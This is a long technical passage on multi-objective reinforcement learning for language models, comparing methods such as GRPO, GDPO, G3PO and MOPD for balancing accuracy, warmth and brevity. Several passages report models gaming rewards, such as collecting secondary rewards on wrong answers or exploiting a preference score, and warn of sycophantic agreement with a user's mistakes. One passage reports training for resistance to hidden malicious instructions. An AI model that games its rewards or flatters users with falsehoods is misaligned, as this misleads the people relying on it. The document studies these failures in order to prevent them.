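Each reward's correlation with itself counts as 1. In the group of answers to the student, correctness has a correlation of −0.58 with both warmth and brevity, which are uncorrelated with each other. The sum of all correlations is 3 − 4 × 0.58, or about 0.69, and its square root is 0.83. Answers A, B and C therefore each get +0.30, and D gets −0.90. C, the wrong answer, still ties with A and B, because changing the divisor for a whole group can't change the order of its answers. Hu and colleagues show that, for each group, the reward part of the update points in the same direction as GRPO's and differs only in size.

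That change in size could affect tone. When only one reward varies, CorrGRPO divides by 1, so the earlier pair of replies that scored 0.68 and 0.70 would get advantages of −0.01 and +0.01 instead of −0.71 and +0.71. A slight preference for unsolicited advice, or a tiny length penalty, would no longer affect training as much as a wrong answer.

Hu and colleagues compared the methods on code, with seven rewards ranging from valid syntax to speed. Their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 47.3% accuracy on four benchmarks with GRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 51.5% with CorrGRPO. CorrGRPO also had the highest average at the three smaller sizes. On the benchmark that matched the training data, the largest model solved 55 of 228 problems with CorrGRPO and 36 with GRPO, and more of the CorrGRPO solutions ran faster than the reference code. Putting CorrGRPO's divisor into GDPO's batch step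 lowered the average slightly, to 48.2%.

They also tested two goals that can conflict directly: completing a user's task and resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material the model reads. On a benchmark the models hadn't trained on, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.9% on a combined measure of both goals when trained with CorrGRPO, compared with 31.4% with GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, CorrGRPO improved the score only from 57.4% to 58.6%.

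### Goals that the model learns at different speeds

A fixed weight may suit the start of training but not the end. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) argues that once a model has nearly mastered a goal, the remaining differences in its scores are mostly noise, which GDPO amplifies.

Suppose the model is almost always brief but rarely warm. A judge gives four replies 0.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95 for brevity, and 0.40, 0, 0 and 0 for warmth. The first reply is clearly the best, and GRPO ranks it first. GDPO gives it only +0.32 and the second reply +0.84, because it scales up the trivial differences in brevity until they count about as much as the real difference in warmth. GRPO can make a similar mistake when the useful differences are as small as the noise.

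SAW (stage-aware dynamic weighting), from June 2026, recalculates the weights at every step from each reward's coefficient of variation over the batch:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation / mean

weight = this reward's coefficient / sum of all the coefficients

If these four replies were the whole batch, brevity would get about 2% of the weight and warmth 98%, so the first reply would win easily. With GDPO, SAW multiplies these weights by the number of goals to keep the overall scale unchanged.

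In tool calling, SAW raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. For a larger model, accuracy hardly changed with GRPO and rose by a percentage point with GDPO. SAW added less than 3% to training time, while a rival method that calculates weights from each goal's effect on the model's parameters more than doubled it.

The other experiment is more relevant to brevity. He and colleagues trained the smaller model to summarise Reddit posts, with Gemini scoring each summary from 0 to 10 for quality and for conciseness:

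| Training | Quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34 | 7.35 |
| GRPO | 8.71 | 9.49 |
| GRPO with SAW | 9.15 | 9.65 |
| GDPO | 9.10 | 9.70 |
| GDPO with SAW | 9.35 | 9.72 |

Both scores rose under every method, so quality and conciseness didn't conflict much here. However, the same judge scored the summaries in training and testing, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge.

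Three of the four answers to the student are correct, so under SAW correctness has a coefficient of only 0.58, while warmth and brevity each have 1. If the whole batch looked like this, correctness would get 22% of the weight and the others 39% each. With GRPO, the wrong answer C would then get +1.08 and the correct answers A and B only +0.28. SAW gives less weight to a goal that the model usually meets, which is sensible for an output format but risky for accuracy.

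A developer can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities. Doubling the weight on correctness puts A and B back ahead of C, but D still comes last. He et al. tested only two goals at a time and did not use fixed priorities.

### Goals that overlap

A developer who wants a kinder model might add separate rewards for warmth, empathy and politeness. If judges give nearly the same answers for all three, the weighted sum counts kindness about three times, even if each of these rewards has the same weight as correctness.

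Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, criticise GDPO for ignoring such overlaps. They also object that one unusual answer can receive most of a group's advantage, as the single warm answer did in the example with 16 answers. Their method, RDPO, limits the influence of extreme scores, then removes the correlations between rewards (a transformation called whitening) before adding them.

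Whitening can backfire when the weights differ. Olaleye and colleagues prove that with two rewards weighted a and b, it reverses the one with the smaller weight whenever their correlation exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²)

With weights of 1 for warmth and 0.5 for empathy, whitening makes the empathy weight negative when the correlation between the judge's two scores exceeds 0.8. If the correlation were 0.9, the weights after whitening would be about 1.33 and −0.25, and training would discourage empathy in replies that were equally warm. Olaleye and colleagues saw such a reversal in mathematics training, where the share of answers that were both correct and in the requested format fell from 67% to 13% while accuracy kept rising. Whitening can't reverse either of two equally weighted rewards, but merging near-duplicates into one reward is simpler and safer.

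The closest test so far of training for accuracy, writing quality and brevity together used RDPO. The Chinese company Meituan used it to train its model LongCat-Flash on mathematics, code, instruction following and general writing in one run. Answers to mathematics and coding problems earned rewards for correctness and brevity. Writing earned rewards for meeting a list of criteria, for scoring well with a preference reward model, and for brevity.

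| LongCat-Flash | Before this training | GRPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 86.1% | 89.5% | 90.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.3% | 77.3% | 78.9% |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard v2) | 70.6% | 82.5% | 89.0% |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 63.1% | 60.9% | 63.8% |

A large model can evidently become much better at writing without losing accuracy in mathematics or code. But Meituan didn't train the large model with GDPO, so it is unclear how much RDPO's extra steps contributed.

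In a smaller model of the same family, the creative writing score fell from 30.1 to 26.1 with GRPO, 24.0 with GDPO and 21.5 with RDPO. Instruction following rose from 72.6% to 76.5%, 78.6% and 83.6%, respectively. Bai and colleagues call the small-scale results encouraging and don't explain the drop in creative writing. A developer who cares about tone would probably want to avoid trading creative writing for instruction following in this way.

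### Whether GDPO beats GRPO elsewhere

Several of these papers used GDPO as a point of comparison, which gives a fairer picture than NVIDIA's results alone. The table shows accuracy after training, or average accuracy where a study used several benchmarks:

| Study | Task and model or number of goals | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tool calling, 1.5 billion parameters | 30.2% | 32.8% |
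| Liu and colleagues | Tool calling, 3 billion | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| He and colleagues | Tool calling, 1.5 billion | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| He and colleagues | Tool calling, 3 billion | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Hu and colleagues | Code, 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | Code, 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | Code, 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Olaleye and colleagues | Tool calling, two goals | 47.9% | 47.4% |
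| Olaleye and colleagues | Tool calling, three goals | 39.7% | 44.6% |
| Olaleye and colleagues | Tool calling, four goals | 51.9% | 51.6% |

GDPO is sometimes a few points better than GRPO and otherwise about equal. Its largest lead here, with three goals, is partly due to GRPO's results varying widely between runs. Olaleye and colleagues also found that a higher score on the weighted training rewards didn't reliably bring higher accuracy on new problems. With four goals, GDPO's training score was well above GRPO's, but its accuracy was no better.

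*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few graphics processors, describes GDPO as an idea that failed, based on one person's small runs. Under its formula, GDPO can fail if a developer adds several minor rewards and gives each the same weight as correctness, because the added rewards dilute the signal from correctness.

### Choosing weights for tone

These methods differ partly in what a weight means. A weight can set how much one reward counts relative to another, so that one correct answer counts as much as two warm ones wherever they occur. GRPO's sum preserves these ratios within each group, provided that the developer has put the scores on sensible scales. A weight can also set a reward's share of influence over training, which is closer to what MO-GRPO and GDPO provide. As Olaleye and colleagues point out, neither meaning is correct in itself, but a developer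 who wants one and uses a method built for the other will get a different balance than intended.

For empathy, it seems safer to have the weights set a fixed trade-off between rewards. A developer can usually say how much accuracy, if any, they would give up for a kinder answer, and that judgement shouldn't depend on how many other answers in the group happened to be kind.

Noise is another reason for caution, because most of these experiments used goals that a program can measure exactly, such as correctness, format and length. The closest they came to tone was readable translation, concise summaries and writing that a reward model scored highly, and none of them measured empathy. Shi and colleagues found that language-model judges are unreliable at choosing the kinder of two similar replies. If every reply in a group is about equally kind, the judge's scores will differ mainly by chance,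 and GDPO will make those differences as large as real ones. Fixed scales, or a divisor like CorrGRPO's, would keep them small, although nobody has tested either with an empathy reward.

A developer can check for the worst outcomes before training starts by writing a few answers whose ranking they are sure of, including a kind wrong one and a cold correct one, and calculating their advantages under the planned weights. They should repeat the calculation with groups in which kind answers are rare and groups in which they are common, because the kind wrong answer may rank last in one and first in the other.

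## Whether accuracy should outrank the other goals or users should set the balance

A developer who wants a curt correct answer to always score higher than a kind wrong one can build that priority into the reward instead of searching for weights that guarantee it. The developer could also let each user choose the balance, since someone checking a tax calculation and someone who has just failed an exam may want very different replies.

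### Rewarding tone only when the answer is correct

A conditional reward counts only if another reward reaches a set threshold. In the group of four answers to the student, warmth and brevity would earn points only when the answer is correct. Answer C confirms −2 and −3, so it scores zero on all three goals:

| Answer | Correct | Warm, if correct | Brief, if correct | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
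| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1.73 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.89 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

These advantages use equal weights and the population standard deviation, and are the values before GDPO's batch step. C now ranks last without any extra weight on correctness. Plain GRPO gives the same order, with +0.90 for A and B, −0.30 for D and −1.51 for C.

The condition also fixes the group of 16 in which GDPO ranked the only warm answer first even though it was wrong. No answer in that group would now earn a warmth reward, so the model would learn to be correct but would learn nothing about warmth.

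Correct answers are certain to stay ahead only if the secondary rewards can't go below zero, as the usual length penalty does.

Verma recommends a gradual condition for tasks where an answer can be partly right. In training a search agent, a plain sum had let the model collect secondary rewards on wrong answers. The version that worked was

reward = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (sum of secondary rewards)

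F1 measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the known answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sigmoid, a smooth curve, rises from 0.5 to 0.73 over that range. A wrong answer gets none of the secondary rewards, a half-right answer gets 31% of them, and a fully right answer gets 73%.

A softer condition may reduce accuracy. *H²R* (2026) describes mathematics training with a secondary reward for good reasoning. Accuracy was 45.65% with a hard condition, under which wrong answers earned nothing, 41.30% with a soft condition and 39.13% with no condition. However, all three figures are multiples of 1/46, so the test may have had only 46 problems, which would make the gap between the hard and soft conditions just two answers.

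### Conditions compared with lower weights

In NVIDIA's mathematics runs, cutting the weight on length to a quarter recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues also tried giving the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy, with the share of answers over 4,000 tokens in brackets. Before training, accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of answers were over 4,000 tokens.

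| Length reward | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer, weight 1 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Any answer, weight 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) |
| Correct answers only | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |

The choice of algorithm still matters with a conditional reward. With GDPO, the condition made the model more accurate than before training, which none of the lower weights had done. With GRPO, it gave the same accuracy as the lower weight but six times as many overlong answers. GRPO's accuracy also fell slightly on three of the other four benchmarks and stayed the same on the fourth.

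Under GDPO, the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3% on AIME, but only from 0.1% to 1.4% on MATH, an easier benchmark. Wrong answers are more common on hard problems, and with the condition, a wrong answer gets no reward for being short. Some of the extra length was probably useful, since accuracy also rose.

### Ranking answers by correctness first

Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, put the priority into the advantage instead of the reward. Their algorithm sorts the answers in a group by correctness and uses a preference score only to order answers that are equally correct. The advantage then depends on rank alone:

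advantage = 2 − 4 × (rank − 1) / (group size − 1)

Tied answers share their average rank. If the preference score is warmth plus brevity, A and B tie for first and each get +1.33, D gets −0.67, and C gets −2 despite having the highest preference score.

In the experiments, the preference score came from a process reward model, which rates the steps of the reasoning. The results therefore concern the quality of reasoning and not warmth. The table gives average accuracy for models with 7 billion parameters:

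| Training | Medical reasoning | Bias in clinical trials | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 35.0% | 28.0% |
| Correctness only, GRPO | 62.7% | 57.7% | 37.4% |
| Both rewards, GRPO with equal weights | – | – | 37.5% |
| Both rewards, GDPO | – | – | 37.6% |
| Both rewards, GRPO with 0.8 on correctness | – | – | 39.5% |
| Both rewards, G3PO | 65.2% | 59.5% | 42.1% |

The G3PO model also scored higher than the correctness-only model on 2,242 open-ended medical questions (48.1% compared with 45.4%). Claude Opus 5 graded the answers against lists of criteria.

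One of Pronesti and colleagues' own comparisons suggests that the gain does not come from giving correctness strict priority, as they conclude. When correctness has a weight of 0.8 and a preference score between 0 and 1 has a weight of 0.2, every correct answer already beats every wrong one, and the weighted sum ranks the answers in exactly the same order as G3PO. The remaining difference of 2.6 points must come from something else, such as the even spacing between ranks, or from chance, which they can't rule out because they ran the mathematics training only once.

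They also trained for three times as long to see what would happen if the model learned to exploit the preference score. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points with GRPO on the summed rewards and by only 0.5 with G3PO. But G3PO's answers grew from 395 to 740 tokens on average, so putting accuracy first did little to keep them short.

Ranking also discards the size of each difference. Two correct replies that a judge scores 0.68 and 0.70 would get −2 and +2 if they were the only two in the group. Ranking therefore seems a poor fit for judges of empathy, whose choices between similar replies are often little better than chance.

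### Requiring a minimum instead

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, propose MOPO, which maximises one goal while keeping the others above minimum levels. For each goal, it estimates how often people would prefer the model's answer to a comparison answer. With one secondary goal, and leaving out the KL penalty, it maximises

preference on the main goal + λ × (preference on the secondary goal − minimum)

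Training raises λ, the weight on the secondary goal, while that goal is below its minimum and lowers it when the goal is above. The developer chooses the minimum and lets the algorithm set the weight.

The invented models from the Pareto front example also show how a minimum for warmth differs from a strict order. Under a strict order, the developer chooses Exact, with 90 for accuracy and 40 for warmth, because no amount of warmth can make up for a lost point of accuracy. If the developer maximises accuracy but requires at least 60 for warmth, the choice is Balanced, with 80 and 70. If the minimum is 50, the developer chooses the model with 85 and 50, which would not have the highest weighted sum under any weights.

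MOPO's minimum applies to an average over many prompts, whereas G3PO compares individual answers to the same prompt. If a developer required 90% accuracy with MOPO and maximised warmth, one answer in ten could still be wrong. Agnihotri and colleagues also constrained an average, keeping the mean reply length within a chosen range while improving helpfulness, but a model can average 200 tokens by writing 20 half the time and 380 the other half.

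Suitable minimums are hard to know in advance, so MOPO regularly resets them to a fraction of the model's recent level. With a fraction of 0.9, a level of 60% gives a minimum of 54%. If the model then dropped to 54%, the next minimum would be about 49%. Because the minimum can keep falling this way, a developer who wants a guarantee should probably use a fixed minimum.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness alone gave normalised scores of 0.76 for helpfulness, −0.42 for humour and −0.23 for harmlessness. With MOPO instead, humour rose to 0.22 and harmlessness to 0.17, but helpfulness fell by about half, to 0.39. The researchers didn't test MOPO with a reward for checkable accuracy.

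### When there is nothing to check

If someone writes, "My dad died on Sunday, and I keep picking up the phone to call him," no program can mark a reply as correct.

With conditional rewards, the developer has to choose what the checker returns. If it returns zero, every reply scores zero and the model learns nothing. If it returns that the condition is met, warmth and brevity count in full. G3PO doesn't require this choice, because all the replies tie on correctness and the preference score alone determines their order.

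MOPO counts the message towards the average for warmth, so warm replies to grieving people can make up for cold ones elsewhere. If half the prompts are emotional, and people prefer the model's warmth 90% of the time on those and 30% on the rest, the average is 60%. The model could then meet a 60% minimum and still be cold to the student with the equation. Separate minimums for different kinds of prompt would prevent this, much as Shi and colleagues set a different tone for each domain.

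Training can enforce a strict order even without a checkable answer. *EchoChat* (2026) describes a way to train models for spoken conversation. A separate language model scores three stages of the trained model's reasoning: recognising the emotion, inferring the person's state of mind and choosing how to support them. Each later stage earns credit only if the earlier ones score well enough. A model that mistook a caller's grief for anger would get no credit for a plausible plan to calm them down. The reliability of this order depends on how accurately the language model scores each stage.

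Accuracy can matter in conversations about grief too. If someone asks whether their father would have lived had they called an ambulance sooner, a judge that scores only warmth might rate a comforting falsehood above an accurate answer.

### Writing the weights into the prompt

Lee and colleagues take the other approach and train one model to follow whatever balance the prompt specifies. Their method, MAESTRO, begins each prompt with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, the reward is a sum weighted by the same percentages, so the model learns to change its answers when the percentages change.

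The result depends on which weights the model trains on. Training mostly on nearly equal weights worked fairly well for harmlessness and helpfulness but left the model with a narrow range when the goals were humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore keeps shifting training towards the weights on which the current model scores worst.

For example, when a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun, a model set to 100% helpful lists animals and recommends hunting as a good way to spend time outdoors. At equal weights, it adds advice about local laws and licences. At 100% harmless, it refuses to answer.

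MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours to train, compared with 101.94 for eleven separate models each trained for one balance of goals, and it generally matched or beat them. Given the same instructions, it also covered four to five times the range of the untrained model, even on a pair of goals it hadn't been trained on. But the untrained model was LLaMA-2-7B, from 2023, and a current model might follow such instructions well without special training. The goals also did not include checkable accuracy.

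Users may also struggle to choose a numerical weight for each goal. Agnihotri and colleagues ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean, and argue that people seldom think in explicit weights. A choice between "brief" and "gentle" would be easier to understand, and the developer could translate it into numbers.

### A separate output layer for each goal

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, tested a method called MAHALO on mathematics, human values and tutoring. The model has one shared body and a separate final layer, called a head, for each goal. Each head scores every possible next token. The researchers trained each head on pairs of better and worse answers for its goal, and the heads' scores can be mixed in any proportion when the model answers.

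In mathematics, the goals were accuracy and engagement, which here meant clear, intuitive explanations instead of terse ones:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.1% | 50.1% |
| One head for both goals | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| Accuracy head | 73.5% | 86.7% |
| Engagement head | 72.7% | 88.4% |
| Both heads, equal weights | 72.5% | 87.3% |

Making the style much more engaging evidently didn't require a loss of accuracy. The same model seems to have both judged engagement and helped select the training examples, so some of the gain may be specific to that model. A preference for fuller explanations probably worked against brevity. Switching from one head to the other changed accuracy by less than a point and engagement by less than two, so a user would hardly notice the setting.

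Separate heads helped more when goals conflicted. In cases where preferences for helpfulness and honesty disagreed, training a single head on both lowered the honesty score from 0.30 to 0.07, while using separate heads with equal weights raised it to 0.35.

Mixing two heads added about 13% to the response time and 7% to memory use. Because the model mixes their scores one token at a time, a weight meant to change the tone can also change the content. Suppose a reply could begin with "Not" or "Yes". The accuracy head scores these words 2 and 0, and the engagement head scores them 0 and 1. With equal weights, the reply begins with "Not" 62% of the time. If the user lowers the weight on accuracy to 0.2, that share falls to 40%, and the model will more often agree with a mistake.

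Shen and colleagues got larger shifts by having the model generate several versions of each step and using a process reward model to choose one. In mathematics, choosing for accuracy raised accuracy from 72.5% to 80.0% but lowered engagement from 87.3% to 85.5%. In tutoring, it raised accuracy from 68.9% to 71.6% but lowered engagement from 45.1% to 38.0%. Scoring the versions took about four times as long as choosing among them at random.

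### Hard problems and small errors

The main objection to putting accuracy first is that tone may go untrained where correct answers are rare. With conditional rewards and GRPO, the model learns about tone from a group of answers only if at least two are correct, because a lone correct answer gets the same advantage whether it is warm or cold. Almost every group of 16 meets this requirement if each answer has a 50% chance of being right, but only about 19% do if the chance is 5%. GDPO reduces this problem because it reinforces a lone correct answer more if it is warm.

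G3PO has the opposite fault. When every answer is wrong, it ranks them by preference alone, so the most pleasant wrong answer gets an advantage of +2, the highest possible. A developer could leave such groups out and teach tone on easier problems and ordinary conversations. It is uncertain whether the tone would carry over to hard problems. In NVIDIA's runs, brevity carried over only partly.

A strict order also depends heavily on the checker. If the checker accepts only digits, a kind reply that correctly gives the solutions as "two and three" ranks below every reply it marks right. If it allows no partial credit, a slip in the last decimal place counts as much as an invented answer, and no amount of kindness can make up for it. A weighted sum would let the other rewards compensate for some of these mistakes.

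### What users could safely choose

The objection to letting users set the balance is that some will choose comfort over truth. A student who turned accuracy to zero could be warmly told that the wrong answers −2 and −3 are right. Others might ask for more warmth during a bad week, forget to change the setting back, and later get a less accurate answer about the dose of a medicine.

People can reasonably want to hear less than the whole truth. Someone whose father has just died may not want a detailed account of how the illness progressed. The model can leave out those details and still put accuracy first, because it isn't saying anything false.

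A developer could therefore always put accuracy first and let users decide the rest. Training would rank answers by correctness, then order equally correct ones by the user's weights for warmth and brevity. With more weight on warmth, G3PO's formula would give B +2 and A +0.67. With more on brevity, those two scores would swap. D would get −0.67 and C −2 in either case. None of these researchers tested this combination, and it wouldn't stop a user from typing "just tell me I'm right". The training prompts would have to include such requests, and the checker would still have to mark a false confirmation as wrong.

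## Whether to train the goals together, in stages or in separate models

After choosing the rewards and their priorities, a developer still has to decide when to apply them. The developer can mix mathematics problems and ordinary conversations in one training run, train on one and then the other, or train a separate copy of the model for each goal and combine the copies afterwards.

### Mathematics and chat in a controlled test

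In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared training the goals together with training them in stages. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no chat training, and used the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts in every stage. A program checked answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored replies to chat prompts. In the mixed runs, half the prompts were mathematics and half were chat, and one of these runs used the reward model for the mathematics too.

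| Training | MATH-500 | AIME | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics only | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat only | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Mixed, program checks mathematics | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mixed, reward model for everything | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
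| Mathematics, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 80.4 | 13.2 | 80.5 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Training on mathematics made the model much better at chat. As in SimpleRL-Zoo, much of the gain probably came from learning to finish an answer. The raw model hit the length limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard prompts, and the mathematics-trained model on 3.2%.

Yin and colleagues also repeated the test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already chat and so had more chat ability to lose. Mathematics training raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2. Chat training raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. Mathematics training therefore did no measurable harm to this model's chat ability, but the run was short, the model was small and its chat scores were low to begin with.

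Chat training also improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The program's checks helped noticeably only on AIME, the hardest test. The MATH-500 score reached 76.4 with only 1,000 chat prompts, which suggests that the training mostly brought out abilities the raw model already had. A model already trained extensively in reasoning would probably gain much less.

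The two chat benchmarks measure general preference, not empathy. A language model compares each reply with one from an older GPT-4 model and picks the better one. The chat training prompts weren't aimed at empathy either, and the largest share, 24%, concerned technology and computing.

The results for length are more directly relevant. The median AlpacaEval reply had 668 tokens before training, about 440 after training with an accuracy reward based on a program's checks, and 729 after chat training with a preference reward. The models answered without a separate reasoning trace and could write at most 3,072 tokens during training, so these results may not hold for models with long traces.

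### Whether mixing or ordering does harm

Both mixed runs scored lower on AlpacaEval than the chat-only run, but they also had half as much chat training. Yin and colleagues trained another model on about 3,000 chat prompts and nothing else, so that it trained on the same number of chat replies as the mixed models, about 31,000. It scored 46.4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 46.5 for the mixed run in which a program checked the mathematics. The mathematics problems seem to have taken up training time without damaging what the model learned from chat.

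The effect of order is harder to judge. Training on mathematics after chat lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2 but slightly raised the Arena-Hard score. When the second stage used checkable questions from many subjects instead, AlpacaEval fell only to 60.4. Training on mathematics and then chat gave the best mathematics scores in the table. This doesn't show that stages are better than mixing, because the staged runs had twice as much training as the others.

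The AlpacaEval score also changed a lot during training, rising from 45.1 to 61.2 in the last five of the chat-only run's 15 passes through the data. A developer probably shouldn't choose a training order based on a difference of a few points on this benchmark.

### What two developers did

The South Korean company Naver trained HyperCLOVA X THINK, a reasoning model from June 2025, in stages. It first used verifiable rewards, then taught the model to keep its reasoning within a requested number of tokens. When training on human preferences came last, the model's reasoning got slightly worse. Naver fixed this by mixing verifiable-reward and human-preference prompts in every batch of the final stage, which preserved the gains from each. The reward model scored only the final answer, so it didn't directly push the reasoning trace towards a pleasant style.

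By contrast, Yin and colleagues' model got better at mathematics when they added chat training after mathematics training. Naver's model had been through much more reasoning training, so it probably had more mathematical skill to lose.

The Chinese company StepFun trained for the goals in stages. According to the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), its model had 600 rounds of training with verifiable rewards and then 300 with human preferences. The finished model scored 87.7% on AIME 2025 and 86.0 on WildBench, the benchmark of varied real requests, compared with 62.9% and 72.4 for Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a model of similar size. These scores show that training in sequence can produce a model that is strong at both, but not whether the preference stage reduced its reasoning ability. StepFun also added 500 rounds with verifiable rewards at the end, which could have restored any reasoning ability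 the model had lost.

### Several teachers for one model

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) gives each goal its own model first. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the method, which the Chinese company Xiaomi used for its model MiMo-V2-Flash. It works as follows:

1. The developer fine-tunes a base model on examples of all the tasks.
2. Copies of this model become specialists. Each one trains with the rewards that suit its own tasks and then stays fixed as a teacher.
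3. Another copy, which will become the combined model, writes an answer to a prompt.
4. The teacher for that kind of prompt processes the answer and calculates, at each point, how likely it would have been to write each possible next token.
5. Training moves the combined model's probabilities towards the teacher's.

"On-policy" means the combined model learns from its own answers. If it only imitated the teachers' answers, it would get no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

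The training minimises a quantity called the reverse KL divergence. At each point in the answer, it is

Σ π(v) × log(π(v) / τ(v))

where the sum runs over every possible next token v, π(v) is the probability that the combined model gives to that token, and τ(v) is the teacher's probability. In words, it measures how much more likely the combined model makes each token than the teacher does, and gives most weight to the tokens that the combined model is likely to write.

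Suppose a reply to the student with the quadratic equation could begin with "x" or "You're". The combined model gives these words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a warm teacher gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is

0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.3) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.7) = 0.78 − 0.25 = 0.53

and training reduces it by making "You're" more likely.

A simpler version uses only the token that the combined model wrote, with log(τ / π) as its advantage. The advantage would be −0.98 for "x" and +1.25 for "You're". GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but here the teacher can reinforce a kind opening and discourage the wrong solution that follows it.

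The weighting could have a side effect on tone, because it penalizes the combined model heavily for writing things its teacher wouldn't, but less for leaving out things the teacher only sometimes writes. If the model can't match a warm teacher exactly, it may keep only the teacher's most common ways of comforting people.

### When short answers get too little training

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with other ways of combining skills in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on a model a tenth of the size, with general coding in place of software engineering. The table shows how much of the specialists' improvement each combined model kept. The two studies calculate the average slightly differently.

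| Method | Ma and colleagues, 30 billion parameters | Gao and colleagues, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 88% | 49% |
| Training in stages | 78% | – |
| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 86% | 72% |
| Plain MOPD | 94% | 36% |
| MOPD with Gao and colleagues' changes | – | 83% |

In the staged run, instruction following was trained first and kept 98% of the specialist model's gain. Mathematics was trained second and kept only 57%, after declining during the software stage that came next. A later stage can evidently damage one earlier skill while leaving another mostly intact.

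Plain MOPD did best in one study but fell well behind joint training in the other. Gao and colleagues attribute their poor result mainly to answer length. Instruction-following tasks made up 20.3% of their prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens the model learned from, because the answers were so short. Almost all the other tokens came from long solutions to mathematics and coding problems.

Supportive replies could easily be affected in the same way. If half the prompts led to 6,000-token solutions and half to 60-token replies, the replies would supply about 1% of the tokens. Ma and colleagues' formula avoids this by averaging within each answer first, so a short reply counts as much as a long solution. This may explain part of the difference between the studies, though the models and tasks also differed.

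Gao and colleagues gave each kind of task a set share of the training signal, then increased the share for tasks where the combined model was furthest behind its teacher. They also updated the comparison with the teacher more often. Together, these changes raised the instruction-following score from 43.6 to 49.6, close to the specialist's 51.1.

The two studies do agree about a method that takes much less compute because it needs no further training. Adding the specialists' parameter changes to the original model kept 72% to 86% of the gains, though the result depends on how much of each change the developer adds. When Ma and colleagues simply averaged the specialists' parameters, the model kept only 33%.

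### Solar Open 2 and Beam

*MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the large models whose developers have adopted MOPD. Two other developers describe how they used it for conversation as well as reasoning.

The South Korean company Upstage trained twelve specialists for Solar Open 2, a model with 250 billion parameters. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists three for reasoning, five for using tools and working as an agent, and four for instruction following, human preference, safety and knowing when not to answer. Each prompt went to only one of these specialists, which served as its teacher.

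In the final stage, Upstage trained the combined model only on its divergence from the teacher, without a reward. The model therefore had no reward to exploit, and it needed to write only one answer per prompt, whereas GRPO needs a group. But Upstage gave up the chance that a reward would push the model beyond its teachers, and a specialist could still pass on bad habits it had learned from its own reward.

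Solar Open 2 scored 95.7% on AIME 2026. In a blind comparison on 835 turns of Korean conversation, it beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash 44.1% of the time, lost 26.6% of the time and tied otherwise. Its widest leads were in alignment, honesty and safety, and the two models were about even on usability. Neither result compares Solar Open 2 with the specialists Upstage combined to make it, so they don't show how much reasoning or conversational skill was lost in combining them.

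Reflection AI, an American company, used only two specialists for Beam, which it released in November 2026. One learned reasoning, coding and other work with tools, and the other learned helpfulness, safety and conversation. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a judge compared each of the conversation specialist's replies with one from another model on nine qualities, including whether it understood what the user wanted, stayed focused, and avoided sounding robotic, preachy, sycophantic or condescending. Because the judge preferred long replies, Reflection then subtracted a penalty for the length of the final answer.

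Reflection collected new human ratings every two weeks. At first, people's overall preference depended most on whether a reply covered everything, but as the model improved, it depended more on whether the reply kept to the point. A reward model trained once, on early replies, could therefore keep rewarding completeness after people had started to want brevity.

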